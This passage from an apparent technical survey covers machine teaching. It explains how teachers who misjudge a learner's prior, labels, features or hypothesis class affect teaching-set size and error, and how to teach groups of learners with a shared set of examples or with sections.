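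To rule out such cases, they assume that every useful example has a close substitute in the labelled part, with the same label and at a distance of at most d in feature space. They also assume *smoothness*: moving the examples in a set by at most d changes any rule's answers on at most λd of them, for some constant λ. With η below 1, the teaching set is then no larger than the one a fully informed teacher would use for an error target of

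(ε·Qmin − a)(1 − η)^(λd) / Q(target),

where Qmin is the smallest starting score.

Wrong features are a harder problem, because the teacher may be mistaken about which rules an example contradicts. If the teacher's features differ from the learner's by at most d, smoothness limits the number of these mistakes to λd for each rule. A wrong rule may have escaped up to λd of the contradictions the teacher counted, and each of those would have multiplied its score by 1 − η. The error bound therefore becomes

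(ε·Qmax + a) / [Q(target)·(1 − η)^(λd)],

provided that some rule makes no errors according to the teacher's own features. The limit on the size of the teaching set is the same as before. With η = 0.5, two miscounted contradictions multiply the error bound by 4. With η = 0.9 they multiply it by 100. A learner that reacts strongly to each example needs fewer of them, but it also suffers more when the teacher misjudges what it sees.

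Smoothness is a substantial assumption, since the most efficient examples are often the ones closest to the boundary between yes and no. Suppose a teacher conveys a cut-off of 0.5 on the line from 0 to 1 by labelling 0.499 "no" and 0.501 "yes". If the learner perceives each point slightly out of place, the two may swap order, and then no cut-off fits them. Labelling 0.4 and 0.6 instead still works if each point is displaced by less than 0.1, but it allows an error of up to 10% even when the learner perceives both points correctly. Zhu found a similar compromise for learners that can't easily tell similar items apart. If learning from two examples a distance s apart requires an effort of c/s, the best distance is c, not the smallest possible.

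The effect depends on how far the points are displaced relative to one another. If a learner can consider every cut-off and sees all points shifted by the same amount, it will shift its cut-off by that amount too and still answer correctly.

Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, tested mismatched features with simulated students and with 480 people. The items to classify lay on a grid, with similar items in neighbouring cells. The teacher, a program, saw the same items in a partly different arrangement and revealed one labelled example from each category. The simulated students gave every other item the label of the nearest example. An item in the middle of its category on the teacher's grid could be at the edge of that category on the student's grid, which made it a poor basis for labelling the rest.

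Students of a less accurate teacher with a grid similar to their own often did better than students of a perfectly accurate teacher with a different one. In the human results, a teacher with no labelling errors and an alignment score of 0.3 did about as well as one with 40% of labels wrong and a score of 0.8. Sucholutsky and colleagues varied the teachers' error rates only in the analysis, so nobody in the study learned from a teacher with those rates.

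The pattern was less clear when each category filled a column of the grid. Many participants then did not label items according to the nearest example, and several seemed to be continuing a tiling pattern. Sucholutsky and colleagues suspect that people have a strong prior against categories shaped like columns. If so, knowing exactly how these participants saw the items would not have been enough to teach them well, because the teacher was also wrong about how they generalised.

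Some examples are also easier to misread than others. Telle and colleagues describe a case with two rules and two examples, where the target rule fits both examples and the other rule fits neither. The learner misjudges whether a rule fits the first example 10% of the time, and the second 20% of the time. A teacher who ignores these errors has no reason to prefer one example over the other. However, the chance that only the target appears to the learner to fit is 81% for the first example and 64% for the second. If the teacher shows both, the chance that the target appears to fit more examples than the other rule does is 89%.

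### The moth and butterfly experiment

Devidze and colleagues tested all four kinds of error on one task, telling moths from butterflies. The pool contained 160 images, 40 from each of two moth and two butterfly species. The simulated learner considered 67 rules, one for each online worker who had labelled the images. Yeo and colleagues explain that an algorithm used the workers' answers to place the images on a plane and to represent each worker as a straight line dividing it. Some rules therefore contain real people's mistakes, such as taking tiger moths for butterflies.

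The learner started with equal scores on all 67 rules and had a learning rate of 0.5. The teacher aimed for an error of 0.1%. Devidze and colleagues compared the misinformed teacher with a fully informed one, and with random sets of examples 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the size of the informed teacher's set.

Teaching still worked well when the assumed prior scores were off by as much as 80%, when the teacher had labels for only half the images, and when each image's position was off by up to 10% of the radius of the data. But as the theory predicts, overestimating the learning rate could leave a large error, and underestimating it could make the teaching set very large.

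Devidze and colleagues say that these results validate their guarantees, but the results support some guarantees more strongly than others. The theorem about the prior is strong enough to explain the observed error, because it limits the error to 0.9%, nine times the 0.1% target, when scores are off by 80%.

The bounds for labels and features divide by the target's starting score, which is only 1/67 here. If the teacher misjudges one rule's error by a single image in 160, the bound for missing labels rises to about 42%. The bound on the size of the teaching set applies only if a is below ε/67, or about 0.0015 percentage points, so with a pool of 160 images every estimate has to be exactly right. The good results with half the labels and with shifted features are encouraging, but a teacher couldn't have inferred them from the theorems. They are therefore mostly evidence about this dataset,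 and results on another might be worse.

### Why the two papers disagree about the prior

Melo and colleagues say that a wrong prior significantly worsens teaching, while Devidze and colleagues say that teaching is fairly robust to it. Both are right about the learners they studied, and their conclusions differ partly because they use different standards of success. In the case where the target is 0, the learner gets within 0.1 after nine examples, which is a failure if the aim is exactly 0 but may be good enough otherwise.

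The prior's influence also fades at different rates in the two learners. For the learner that estimates an average, cutting the error tenfold takes about ten times as many examples. For the learner that scores rules, with η = 0.5, four more contradictions of every wrong rule are enough for the same cut. The same mistake about the prior therefore takes far fewer extra examples to repair when the learner scores rules.

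A prior that looks only slightly wrong on a graph can fall outside Devidze and colleagues' theorem, which requires the assumed prior to be within fixed factors of the true one for every rule. Two bell curves of equal width with different centres never satisfy this. If the teacher assumes a curve centred on 1 and the true one is centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio of assumed to true density at a value v is e^(1.5 − v). At the target, 0, the teacher overstates the density by a factor of about 4.5. The ratio grows without limit as v decreases and falls towards zero as v increases.

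The theorem about the learner's prior doesn't require equal starting scores, such as those in the moth experiment. They are still a favourable case, because the bounds for labels and features get weaker the less weight the learner gives the target.

Both papers also assume that the learner doesn't consider why the teacher chose each example. Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020), in *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, studied a learner that does. The teacher picks examples at random, favouring those that would best convey the target given what the learner currently seems to believe. The learner makes the same calculation to interpret each example. If both start from the same prior, and it gives the target some weight, the learner's beliefs converge on the target.

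If the learner's prior differs from the one the teacher assumes, the teacher may become convinced that the learner has finished while the learner still has doubts. The teacher then sees every example as equally good and picks uniformly at random, but the learner still interprets each example as if it were chosen to teach it something. Wang and colleagues proved that these random examples eventually make the learner certain of some rule, and that the probability of it settling on any particular rule equals its expected belief in that rule when the random examples began. A learner that is 80% sure of the target at that point therefore has a 20% chance of becoming certain of a false rule, and more examples don't help because they cause this certainty.

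Wang and colleagues conjecture, based on simulations with three and four rules, that the chance of success is at least 1 − ε/q. Here ε is now the distance between the two priors, and q is the weight the teacher thinks the learner gives the target. If the distance is 0.05, the conjectured minimum is 90% when q is 0.5 and 50% when q is 0.1.

### A learner that gives the target no weight

None of these results hold if the learner's prior gives the target zero weight. Bayesian updating multiplies each rule's weight by some number, so a weight of zero stays zero. As Wang and colleagues note, no Bayesian inference can then reach the right answer. The theorem of Devidze and colleagues doesn't apply either, because any positive weight the teacher assumes is too large by an infinite factor.

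A tiny weight is much less serious than a weight of zero. With η = 0.5, a target that starts at one millionth of its rival's score catches up after 20 examples that contradict the rival. The learner that estimates an average never rules out any value, so it eventually converges on the target, but it needs more examples the more confident it is in its prior guess. If that guess is 2 and counts for 1,000 examples, the estimate is still 1 after 1,000 repetitions of the target 0.

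When the learner gives the target rule zero weight, carefully chosen examples can be worse than ordinary ones. Suppose there are ten objects and two rules besides the target. Rule A is wrong only about object 10, and rule B is wrong about objects 1 to 5. The teacher believes that the learner gives all three rules equal weight, but the learner splits its weight between A and B and gives the target none. The learner's learning rate is 0.5.

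A teacher aiming for an error of 1% could show object 1 and object 10 six times each, correctly labelled. Devidze and colleagues' stopping rule requires at least twelve examples here, and by the teacher's calculation these bring the expected error down to 0.9%. But six of the examples contradict A, the best rule this learner can reach, and six contradict B, so the learner remains evenly split between them and its expected error stays at 30%. Showing each of the ten objects once would have contradicted A once and B five times. The learner would then have favoured A by 16 to 1, with an expected error of about 12%.

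## Choosing examples without knowing the hypothesis class

Dasgupta and colleagues studied an oblivious teacher, who knows that a consistent learner uses one of k hypothesis classes but doesn't know which one. Every class contains the target, and t examples would be enough to teach it if the teacher knew which class the learner uses.

One safe option is to give the learner all k teaching sets together. Whichever class the learner uses, the combined set includes a teaching set for it, and the other examples don't mislead it because they are true of the target. This takes at most tk examples, and fewer if the sets overlap. Dasgupta and colleagues constructed two families of classes for which no smaller set is safe and giving tk examples means labelling every object.

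### Learners that each look at one number

Suppose there are six objects, each described by three numbers. Three of the objects are (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and the other three are their negatives, such as (−1, −2, −3). The target labels an object yes if all its numbers are positive. The learner uses a decision stump, a rule that looks at only one of the three numbers and labels the object yes if that number is greater than some threshold w. The teacher doesn't know which number the learner looks at, but a threshold of 0 matches the target whichever number it is.

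| The learner looks at | (1, 2, 3) looks like | (2, 1, 3) looks like | (2, 3, 1) looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first number | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The second number | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The third number | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A learner that looks at the first number needs two examples, (1, 2, 3) labelled yes and (−1, −2, −3) labelled no. They leave only thresholds from −1 up to (but not including) 1, all of which classify the six objects correctly. If the teacher labels every object except (1, 2, 3), the learner can set its threshold at 1.5, which fits all five examples but misclassifies (1, 2, 3). If the teacher leaves out only (−1, −2, −3) instead, a threshold of −1.5 fits the other five and misclassifies that object. The learners that look at the second and third numbers each need one of the other two pairs for the same reason, so a teacher who doesn't know which number the learner looks at has to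 label all six objects.

The proof for any k works the same way. Let x(i) be the list 2, 3, …, k with a 1 inserted at position i, and let the pool consist of these k points and their negatives. If the teacher leaves out x(i), every remaining positive point has at least 2 at position i, so a learner that looks at position i can set its threshold at 1.5 and get x(i) wrong. If the teacher leaves out −x(i), the same learner can set its threshold at −1.5 and get −x(i) wrong. So only the whole pool of 2k points is safe for all k classes.

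In this construction, a teacher who doesn't know the class can't rely on picking examples close to the boundary between yes and no, because a different pair of objects is closest to the boundary for each learner. The mismatch is much larger than the slight shifts in features for which Devidze and colleagues could limit the harm.

### Learners that allow exceptions in different places

In the second construction, all the candidate classes use the same features and the teacher knows them, but this doesn't help. Finding out which features the learner uses is therefore not always enough, though the stumps might suggest that it is.

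The target is again "never yes", and every wrong rule gives yes to exactly one object. Dasgupta and colleagues divide the objects into k equal groups, and each class contains the target and the wrong rules for one group. With twelve objects in three groups of four, the first class consists of "never yes", "only 1", "only 2", "only 3" and "only 4", so teaching the target takes four examples, one to rule out each wrong rule. A teacher who doesn't know which class the learner has must label all twelve objects, since the learner's class could include the wrong rule for any object left out.

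Both constructions require that, for every object, some candidate class has a rule that is wrong about that object and no other. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) uses this pattern to define the *star number* of a class. It is the size of the largest set of objects for which the class has a central rule and, for each object in the set, another rule that differs from the central one on that object and no other in the set. Thresholds on a line have a star number of 2. Intervals have an infinite star number because, for any number of points, each point can lie in a small interval that contains none of the others.

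Hanneke and Yang proved that teaching the hardest target on the hardest pool of m points takes a number of examples equal to the smaller of m and the star number. This also applies to a teacher with k candidate classes, because a set that is safe for all of them is a teaching set for their union. The star number is 2 for a single stump class and at least 2k for the union of k of them.

### The comparison with random examples

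Dasgupta and colleagues extend the result to infinite domains using the *VC dimension* of a class, written d, which is the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can label the smaller of two numbers yes and the larger one no. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2. Every class in the two constructions has a VC dimension of 1, so they are all simple by this measure.

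Suppose the teacher wants an error of at most ε on objects from some distribution. Given on the order of d/ε random points from that distribution, with high probability any rule in the class that matches the target on all of them has an error of at most ε. (For a learner that may pick any consistent rule, the standard bound that Hanneke and Yang quote has an extra factor of log(1/ε).) Dasgupta and colleagues use these points as the pool. If an oblivious teacher has to label the whole pool, the teaching set has on the order of d/ε examples. Learning from random examples also takes at least on the order of d/ε examples in the worst case. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) quotes a lower bound of (d − 1)/(32ε). Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that a teacher who doesn't interact with the learner can do no better than provide random examples.

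The two constructions don't quite establish this. They show that matching the target on every point in the pool can require every label, but an error of ε allows some mismatches. In the second construction, a learner that has seen no examples is wrong about at most one object.

A small change to the construction fills the gap. Take 500 equally likely objects in 50 groups of ten, and let each class allow any combination of exceptions within its own group, which gives it a VC dimension of d = 10. An error of ε = 1% means five wrong objects. A teacher who knows the group needs to label only five of its objects, while one who doesn't has to label five in every group, or 250 in all. In general, the second teacher needs d/(4ε) examples, so the claim has the right order of magnitude.

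It is still only a claim about orders of magnitude. In this example, teaching a given learner with 95% probability takes about 600 random draws, whereas the 250 chosen examples always work.

A teacher can choose examples at random without a list of candidate classes. Suppose the teacher knows only that the learner's class has a VC dimension of 1. For any fixed teaching set, there is a class with just two rules, the target and a rule that is right on the chosen examples and wrong everywhere else, so a learner with that class may get everything else wrong. Such a class also exists for every random sample, but the learner's class doesn't depend on which sample the teacher draws, and for any particular class few large samples are bad. A teacher who knows only the VC dimension therefore does better drawing examples at random than using any fixed set.

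### Assumptions that would rescue a fixed set

These results use candidate classes chosen to be as difficult as possible. If one candidate contains all the others, a teaching set for it works for every learner on the list. It also helps if the teacher can rule out very small exceptions. Hanneke and Yang showed that intervals between 0 and 1 with minimum width w have a star number between 2/w (rounded down) and two more than that. If the minimum width is 0.1, 22 examples are enough for any target, however many points the pool contains.

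The stump result also holds only if the teacher must use objects from the pool. If the teacher can make up new ones, labelling (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) yes and (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5) no teaches all three learners, because it forces every threshold to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Inventing objects doesn't help with the second construction, where each exception concerns a single object.

Another assumption is that the learner may pick any rule that fits. Suppose instead that it places its threshold halfway between the nearest yes and no examples. Then (1, 2, 3) and (−1, −2, −3) put the threshold at 0 whichever number the learner looks at, so two examples teach every candidate. This learner is a simple case of a *max-margin* learner, which keeps its boundary as far as possible from the examples. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that two points can teach a max-margin learner any straight boundary, if the boundary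 lies halfway between them and at right angles to the line joining them. But a real data set is unlikely to contain such a pair.

Hanneke, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for ERMs*, studied how well a teacher can do with the examples in a given data set. If a straight boundary separates the yes and no examples, a max-margin learner can classify the whole set correctly after seeing at most one more well-chosen example than there are features. If the learner may instead pick any straight boundary that fits, and there are two or more features, its worst-case error after the best n examples shrinks only about as fast as 1/n. Knowing how the learner chooses among rules can therefore save many examples. However, the teacher generally still has to know the features to find those examples. The stumps are an exception only because their pool is symmetrical.

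In the second construction, a learner known to prefer "never yes" to every exception needs no examples, as with the empty set earlier. If the learner instead picks at random among the rules that fit, and its class contains only the target and one exception, it will be right half the time with no examples. In *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour*, Cicalese, Filho and colleagues (2020) proved better bounds for learners that choose at random, but their teacher interacts with the learner.

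For the stumps, almost all of the examples are needed only because the learner must make no errors. Suppose the teacher shows only (1, 2, …, k), labelled yes, and its negative, labelled no. A learner that looks at position i then has a threshold below i. Every positive point except x(i) has at least i at that position, so x(i) is the only positive point the learner can get wrong. By the same reasoning, −x(i) is the only negative point it can get wrong, and no threshold gets both wrong. With k = 500, these two examples guarantee an error of at most 0.1%, while guaranteeing no errors takes a thousand examples.

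Telle and colleagues propose a definition that allows for this. A *PAC teaching set* (for "probably approximately correct") must give the learner at least probability p of choosing a rule that matches the target on at least a fraction q of the objects. If the learner checks the examples without mistakes, the two examples meet this standard with p = 1 and q = 0.999. An error rate of 0.1% may still be unacceptable if the one object the learner gets wrong is a rare but dangerous case.

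Tolerating some error is not always enough, though. The example with 500 objects allows an error of 1%, yet the teacher still needs 50 times as many examples as one who knows the group, because there are 50 candidates whose exceptions don't overlap. To use fewer examples, the teacher needs to know more about the class or about how the learner chooses, or must be able to test the learner between examples.

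### When the target lies outside the learner's class

So far every candidate class has contained the target. If the learner's class doesn't contain it, a consistent learner may have no rule that fits all the examples. A more realistic learner outputs whichever rule makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. The teacher then tries to lead the learner to the rule in its class with the lowest error relative to the target.

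When a learner does not consider the target rule, a teaching set for the target can lead it away from the best rule it does consider. Suppose the target on the numbers 1 to 10 is "2 to 3", and the teacher wrongly believes that the learner considers intervals. The teaching set labels 2 and 3 "yes" and 1 and 4 "no". The learner actually considers the ten thresholds from "1 or more" to "10 or more". It chooses "2 or more", which makes the fewest mistakes on these four examples, only one, but is wrong on seven of the ten numbers. Its best rule is "10 or more", which is wrong on three. Labelling all ten numbers would have led it to that rule, and so would the single example "9, no", which contradicts every other threshold.

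A teacher who thinks the learner might use either class can add "8, no" and "9, no" to the original four examples. The interval learner still gets the target exactly. The threshold learner now finds three mistakes in "2 or more" and two in "10 or more", so it picks "10 or more", the best rule in its class. A fixed set of examples can therefore work for a short list of candidate classes, even when some of them don't contain the target.

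The example "9, no" works because the best threshold gets it right and all the others get it wrong. A teacher who knows the class can generalise this by choosing examples that the best rule gets entirely right, but on which every much worse rule makes at least one mistake. The learner then picks a rule that makes no mistakes on them, which excludes the much worse rules. Hanneke and colleagues proved that, for classes with a finite VC dimension, the best n examples bring any mistake-minimising learner within about 1/n of the lowest error its class allows. With random examples, the gap shrinks only as 1/√n.

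Random examples do worse here because they include the ones that the best rule gets wrong. Suppose the right answer is yes for 52% of a very large pool, and the learner can only choose between "always yes" and "always no". A teacher needs only one example, labelled yes. Random sampling needs about 1,700 examples for a 95% chance that most are labelled yes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier proof that, for some classes, getting within ε of the best rule takes at least order d/ε² random examples, even if every object has one fixed correct label. When the target is in the class, order d/ε is enough.

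A teacher who doesn't know the hypothesis class can't tell which examples the best rule in it classifies correctly. A large random sample is a reasonable choice, even though it requires many examples, because it contains easy and difficult objects in roughly their true proportions. The four examples for "2 to 3" misled the threshold learner because half of them were labelled yes, while only a fifth of the numbers are yes under the target rule.

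Similar problems arise when the teacher demonstrates behaviour instead of labelling objects. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes a learner that moves around a grid collecting stars worth 1 point and plus signs worth 0.9, but refuses to spend much time near green cells. The best behaviour is to go to the nearest star and stay there, which this learner will not do. If the teacher demonstrates it anyway, the learner copies it as closely as its constraint allows and scores lower than it would have after a demonstration of the best behaviour that satisfies the constraint. The teacher has to know the constraint to choose that demonstration. Tschiatschek and colleagues note that a teacher who doesn't know the constraint and gets no feedback can generally do no better than ignore it.

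## One set of examples for learners who differ

Suppose a teacher knows only that a learner's prior guess lies somewhere between 10 and 20. Covering every possibility requires the same examples as teaching a whole room of learners whose known prior guesses fill that range. In both cases the teacher looks for the smallest set that satisfies

largest error of any learner on the list ≤ tolerance,

and it makes no difference whether the list describes people in a room or possibilities in the teacher's mind. The k candidate hypothesis classes that Dasgupta and colleagues considered are equivalent to a room of k learners for the same reason.

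A teacher with many learners can avoid the problem by dividing them into groups and giving each group its own examples. With a single learner, the teacher would first have to find out which group it belongs to.

### Two ridge learners and the class teaching dimension

The earlier pair of ridge learners, with penalties of 0 and 0.5, could not both learn the target slope exactly from the same examples. Zhu, Liu and Lopes point out in *No Learner Left Behind* (2017) that this holds for any two different penalties. Let s be the sum of x² over the examples and p the sum of xy. A learner with penalty λ learns the slope p/(λ + s). For two learners with penalties λ and λ′ to both learn the target slope θ, p must equal both θ(λ + s) and θ(λ′ + s), which is possible only if θ is zero or the penalties are the same.

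The teacher therefore has to accept some error. Zhu and colleagues define the *class teaching dimension* as the size of the smallest single set of examples that brings every learner in the group within an error of ε of the target. They measure error as squared distance, so ε = 0.25 allows each learner's estimate to be off by up to 0.5. Adding a learner or choosing a smaller ε can never lower the class teaching dimension.

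### Learners with different prior guesses

For Bayesian learners who estimate an average, the number has a simple formula. As before, a learner gives its prior guess m the weight of w examples. After n examples that add up to S, its estimate is

(w·m + S) / (w + n).

Suppose the learners share the same w but have different prior guesses, and let R be the distance between the lowest and highest guesses. After all the learners see the same n examples, their lowest and highest estimates are wR/(w + n) apart. The values the teacher picks shift every estimate by the same amount, so only a larger n brings the estimates closer together.

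The teacher does best to place the target midway between the two extreme estimates. Each of those learners is then off by wR/(2(w + n)), and everyone else is closer. This error is at most √ε if

n ≥ w(R/(2√ε) − 1).

The class teaching dimension is the right-hand side rounded up, with a minimum of 1. But a group needs no examples if everyone in it starts within the tolerance.

Suppose the target is 0, the prior guesses run from 10 to 20, ε is 0.25, and w is 1, so the prior and the data have the same variance. The formula gives 10 − 1 = 9 examples. The teacher can show −15 once and then 0 eight times. The learner that started at 10 ends at −0.5, and the one that started at 20 ends at 0.5.

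The value −15 is the single example that would exactly teach a learner whose prior guess was 15. The teacher in effect teaches the middle learner and then repeats the target until the others are close enough. Zhu and colleagues note that this gives some justification for the common practice of teaching to the average student, although "average" here means the midpoint between the extremes.

The number of examples needed depends on the spread of the learners' guesses, not on how many learners there are. Two learners with guesses of 10 and 20 need nine examples, and so do a million learners whose guesses span the same range. Adding one learner with a guess of 30 doubles the spread and raises the number of examples to 19.

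### The same calculation for ridge learners

For ridge learners, Zhu and colleagues limit x to values between −1 and 1. If the penalties run from λ₁ to λ₂ and the target slope θ is larger than the tolerated error, the teacher needs

n ≥ |θ|(λ₂ − λ₁)/(2√ε) − (λ₁ + λ₂)/2,

again rounded up and with a minimum of 1. Only the extreme penalties matter. For the earlier pair with penalties of 0 and 0.5 and a target slope of 2, a tolerated slope error of 0.1 requires five examples. The teacher can show (1, 2.095) five times, which gives slopes of about 2.095 and 1.905.

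This drawback depends on the limit on x. Without that limit, the extreme point (100, 200) from the earlier example would teach both learners better than these five examples.

### When splitting the group pays

Zhu and colleagues also let the teacher divide the group into sections with separate examples, and they count the examples given to all sections together. One example is enough for a section of Bayesian learners if their prior guesses span no more than

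2√ε(1 + 1/w).

In the case above, this width is 2. The teacher can form five sections, from 10–12 to 18–20, and show them −11, −13, −15, −17 and −19 respectively. That takes five examples instead of nine, and each learner sees only one.

The saving depends on how firmly the learners hold their prior guesses. The table keeps the spread at 10 and ε at 0.25.

| Weight of the prior guess (w) | One shared set | Sections with one example each |
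|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 | 900 | 10 |

When learners hold strongly to their biases, a shared set of examples must be very large, because the teacher can only reduce the effect of their differences by adding more examples. In a group of learners with similar biases, there is little difference to reduce, and one sufficiently extreme example cancels the bias they share.

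Splitting learners into more sections than necessary wastes effort. A thousand learners spread across the range would need a thousand examples if each were taught separately. The best division also depends on where the learners are within the range, which doesn't affect the size of the shared set. If everyone's guess is either 10 or 20, two sections with one example each teach them all exactly, while a shared set still needs nine examples.

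The teacher has to put similar learners in the same section. Zhu and colleagues simulated 1,000 ridge learners with penalties from 0.1 to 10, a target slope of 1 and a tolerated slope error of 0.1. Teaching all the learners with one shared set took 45 examples, while the best division took 12, one for each of 12 sections. Equal-sized sections of learners with neighbouring penalties took at least 21 examples in total. Random sections did not help, because each still contained almost the full range of penalties and needed about as many examples as the whole group.

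All of these results assume that the teacher knows every learner's prior guess or penalty, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

### Teaching a group while watching it

Yeo and colleagues studied an interactive teacher with N learners that update by gradient steps. Each learner uses d weights to predict a number from an input. The learners start with different weights and have different learning rates, but all receive the same example at each step. The teacher has access to every learner's current weights and learning rate, and can create any input below a certain size.

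A correctly labelled example changes a learner's error only along the direction of the input. As with the single-weight learner earlier, it multiplies that part of the error by 1 − ηγ², where η is the learning rate and γ is now the length of the input. It therefore removes a fraction

α = ηγ²(2 − ηγ²)

of the squared error in that direction. At each step, the teacher picks the direction that most reduces the squared error averaged over the group.

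With a single learner, this direction is simply the learner's own error. With many learners, the errors point in different directions, but they span at most k dimensions, where k is the smaller of d and N. At least one direction then offers 1/k or more of the total possible reduction. If α is at least α_min for every learner, each example cuts the average squared error by a fraction of α_min/k or more, so the number of examples is at most of order

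(k/α_min) · log(1/ε).

Yeo and colleagues estimate that a shared sequence needs on the order of min(d, N)·log(1/ε) examples for N learners with d weights each, compared with N·log(1/ε) for teaching everyone separately. With 300 learners and 25 weights, the multiplier is 25 instead of 300. In their simulation of such a group, the shared sequence took a few hundred examples at most, while individual lessons took more than 2,000 in total. However, each learner must go through the entire shared sequence, which is longer than an individual lesson would be.

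As with the Bayesian learners, a larger group need not require more examples once it has more members than there are dimensions. But the shorter formula leaves out α_min, which can be very small when learning rates differ. The teacher has to keep inputs small enough for the fastest learner, or that learner will overshoot. If the fastest rate is 100 times the slowest and the input size suits the fastest, α is about 0.02 for the slowest learner, and the bound is about fifty times larger than if everyone learned at the fastest rate. Yeo and colleagues suggest grouping learners whose rates are within a factor of two of one another.

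To decide how finely to split the learners into groups, they add the teacher's total number of examples to a multiple of the average number each learner sees. They write that a single group is best if only the teacher's total counts. In their own simulation, however, grouping learners by learning rate lowered even that total when the rates varied widely.

When all learners learned at the same rate, giving them the same examples minimised the total number the teacher had to show. In a version of the moth and butterfly task, 60 simulated learners made up to four kinds of mistake. One shared example showed a tiger moth, which was useful for learners who mistook tiger moths for butterflies but less so for those who mistook butterflies for moths. Grouping learners by their mistakes required only a few more examples from the teacher and considerably reduced the number each learner saw.

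The guarantee also holds if the teacher's view of the learners' weights is noisy, but the permitted noise is tiny and shrinks in proportion to ε and roughly to 1/d. Suppose there are 25 weights, all learners have the same α, the weights stay within a distance of 1 of zero, and ε is 0.1. The learners may then end up about 0.3 from the target, but the teacher's view of each learner may be off by only about 0.001.

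In the simulation, much larger noise raised the number of examples, but the number stayed far below the total for individual lessons. This is plausible because the labels remain correct, and a correct example never moves one of these learners away from the target as long as the inputs aren't too large. A teacher who misjudges the learners' weights therefore only wastes examples.

*Nonparametric Teaching for Multiple Learners* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different problem, in which each learner has its own target and can receive its own examples.

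### Examples that help only some of the learners

In these cases, the same examples move every learner towards the target, so the number of learners matters less than how widely they differ. Taşkesen (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding*, studied learners who do not all progress from the same examples, because a lesson on a concept has no effect on a learner that lacks the prerequisites.

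Taşkesen proved that, for any number k of learner types and any length L of at least two lessons, there are k types that start with the same knowledge and can each reach the same target in L lessons when taught individually. But the shortest common sequence that works for all of them has k(L − 1) + 1 lessons. In the construction, each type has its own chain of L − 1 prerequisites, which the other types can't follow, and only the final lesson is useful to every type.

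With five types and L = 4, the common sequence takes 16 lessons. Separate courses would take 20 in total, so sharing still saves the teacher four lessons, but each learner attends 16 lessons instead of four.

The theorem shows only that such learners are possible, and learners whose prerequisites overlap need fewer lessons. Taşkesen describes two learners who can count and need to learn multiplication. Both have to learn addition and spatial arrays first, but one needs addition before arrays and the other needs arrays before addition. For two types of learner and three different lessons, the formula gives five lessons in total, but the sequence addition, arrays, addition, multiplication teaches both learners in four.

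Sometimes no shared set of examples works, however long it is. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) considers learners who watch demonstrated actions, infer which outcomes are rewarding, and then plan their own behaviour. Suppose one action leads in two moves to a reward of 2 per step, and another leads directly to a reward of 1 per step. The first action always succeeds for learner A, but it often fails for learner B and has to be repeated. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, B should choose the smaller reward when the first action succeeds less than one time in nine.

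Demonstrating the first action misleads B, and demonstrating the second misleads A. If the teacher demonstrates neither, both learners may conclude that the actions are equally good. Lopes and Melo proved that a shared demonstration can teach both learners without error only if the same behaviour is best for both under the target reward. Otherwise, the teacher cannot make the error arbitrarily small by giving more demonstrations. The labels in the earlier cases were true for every learner, but here the correct action depends on who is acting.

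Teaching learners partly together can still help. In a simulated tooth-brushing task, one of two learners couldn't hold the brush and the toothpaste at the same time. When both saw the same demonstration, the pair lost an average of 4% or 50% of the attainable value, depending on which learner it was designed for. Showing the common steps to both and the remaining steps separately let both learn fully, with 11% less demonstration than separate teaching. In a task about adding numbers, Lopes and Melo found no such reduction, because the learners' best methods had no useful steps in common.

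*Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Melo and Lopes, 2021) compares this approach with choosing the best single demonstration for the whole group. The single demonstration takes the least effort, but some learners may not fully learn the task from it.

### The worst-off learner and the average learner

The class teaching dimension limits the error of the worst-off learner. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* notes that a teacher who wants to limit the average error instead needs a distribution over learners, such as how many of each kind there are.

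Suppose there are 100 Bayesian learners with w = 1, a target of 0 and ε = 0.25, and that 99 have a prior guess of 10 and one has a prior guess of 20. Covering the worst case takes nine examples, as before. But a teacher who only wants the average squared error to be at most 0.25 needs just one example, −10.1. The 99 learners are then off by 0.05 each and the other is off by 4.95, nearly ten times the 0.5 that the worst-case standard allows.

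For these learners, the average standard requires

n ≥ w(standard deviation of the prior guesses/√ε − 1).

Under the average standard, the standard deviation replaces half the spread in the worst-case formula. The standard deviation is never larger than half the spread, so the average standard never requires more examples than the worst-case standard. The two require the same number if half the learners are at each extreme.

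The average standard limits how many learners can fail badly. If the average squared error is at most 0.25, no more than a quarter of the learners can be off by more than 1. But any one learner can still have a large error. In a group of 100, one person can be off by as much as 5.

Choosing examples for the worst case increases the error for most learners. Nine examples chosen this way leave the 99 learners off by 0.5 each, because the teacher has aimed midway between them and the one outlier. Nine examples aimed at the average guess of 10.1 would leave them off by only 0.01 and the outlier off by 0.99. A teacher who cares only about the largest error has no reason to prefer the second set, even though it is better for 99 of the 100 learners.

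A third option is to ignore a fixed fraction of the group and plan for the worst case among the rest. Zhu and colleagues call this ethically questionable but say that it happens in practice. Here, if the teacher ignores 1% of the learners, the single example −10 teaches the other 99 exactly and leaves the outlier off by 5.

The choice matters less for Yeo and colleagues' learners. If the average squared error in a group of N is below ε/N, every learner's squared error is below ε. Each example removes at least a fixed fraction of the average error, so lowering the average from ε to ε/N takes only a number of extra examples proportional to log N.

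Sucholutsky and colleagues simulated a teacher who chose one labelled example per category to maximise the average accuracy of a group whose members arranged the items differently. Accuracy was high for a group of one, fell rapidly as the group grew, and then levelled off. Larger groups were drawn from the same varied pool, so size and diversity increased together. The levelling off fits with diversity causing the drop, since a moderately large group already contains most of the pool's variety, but the simulation didn't separate the effects of diversity and size.

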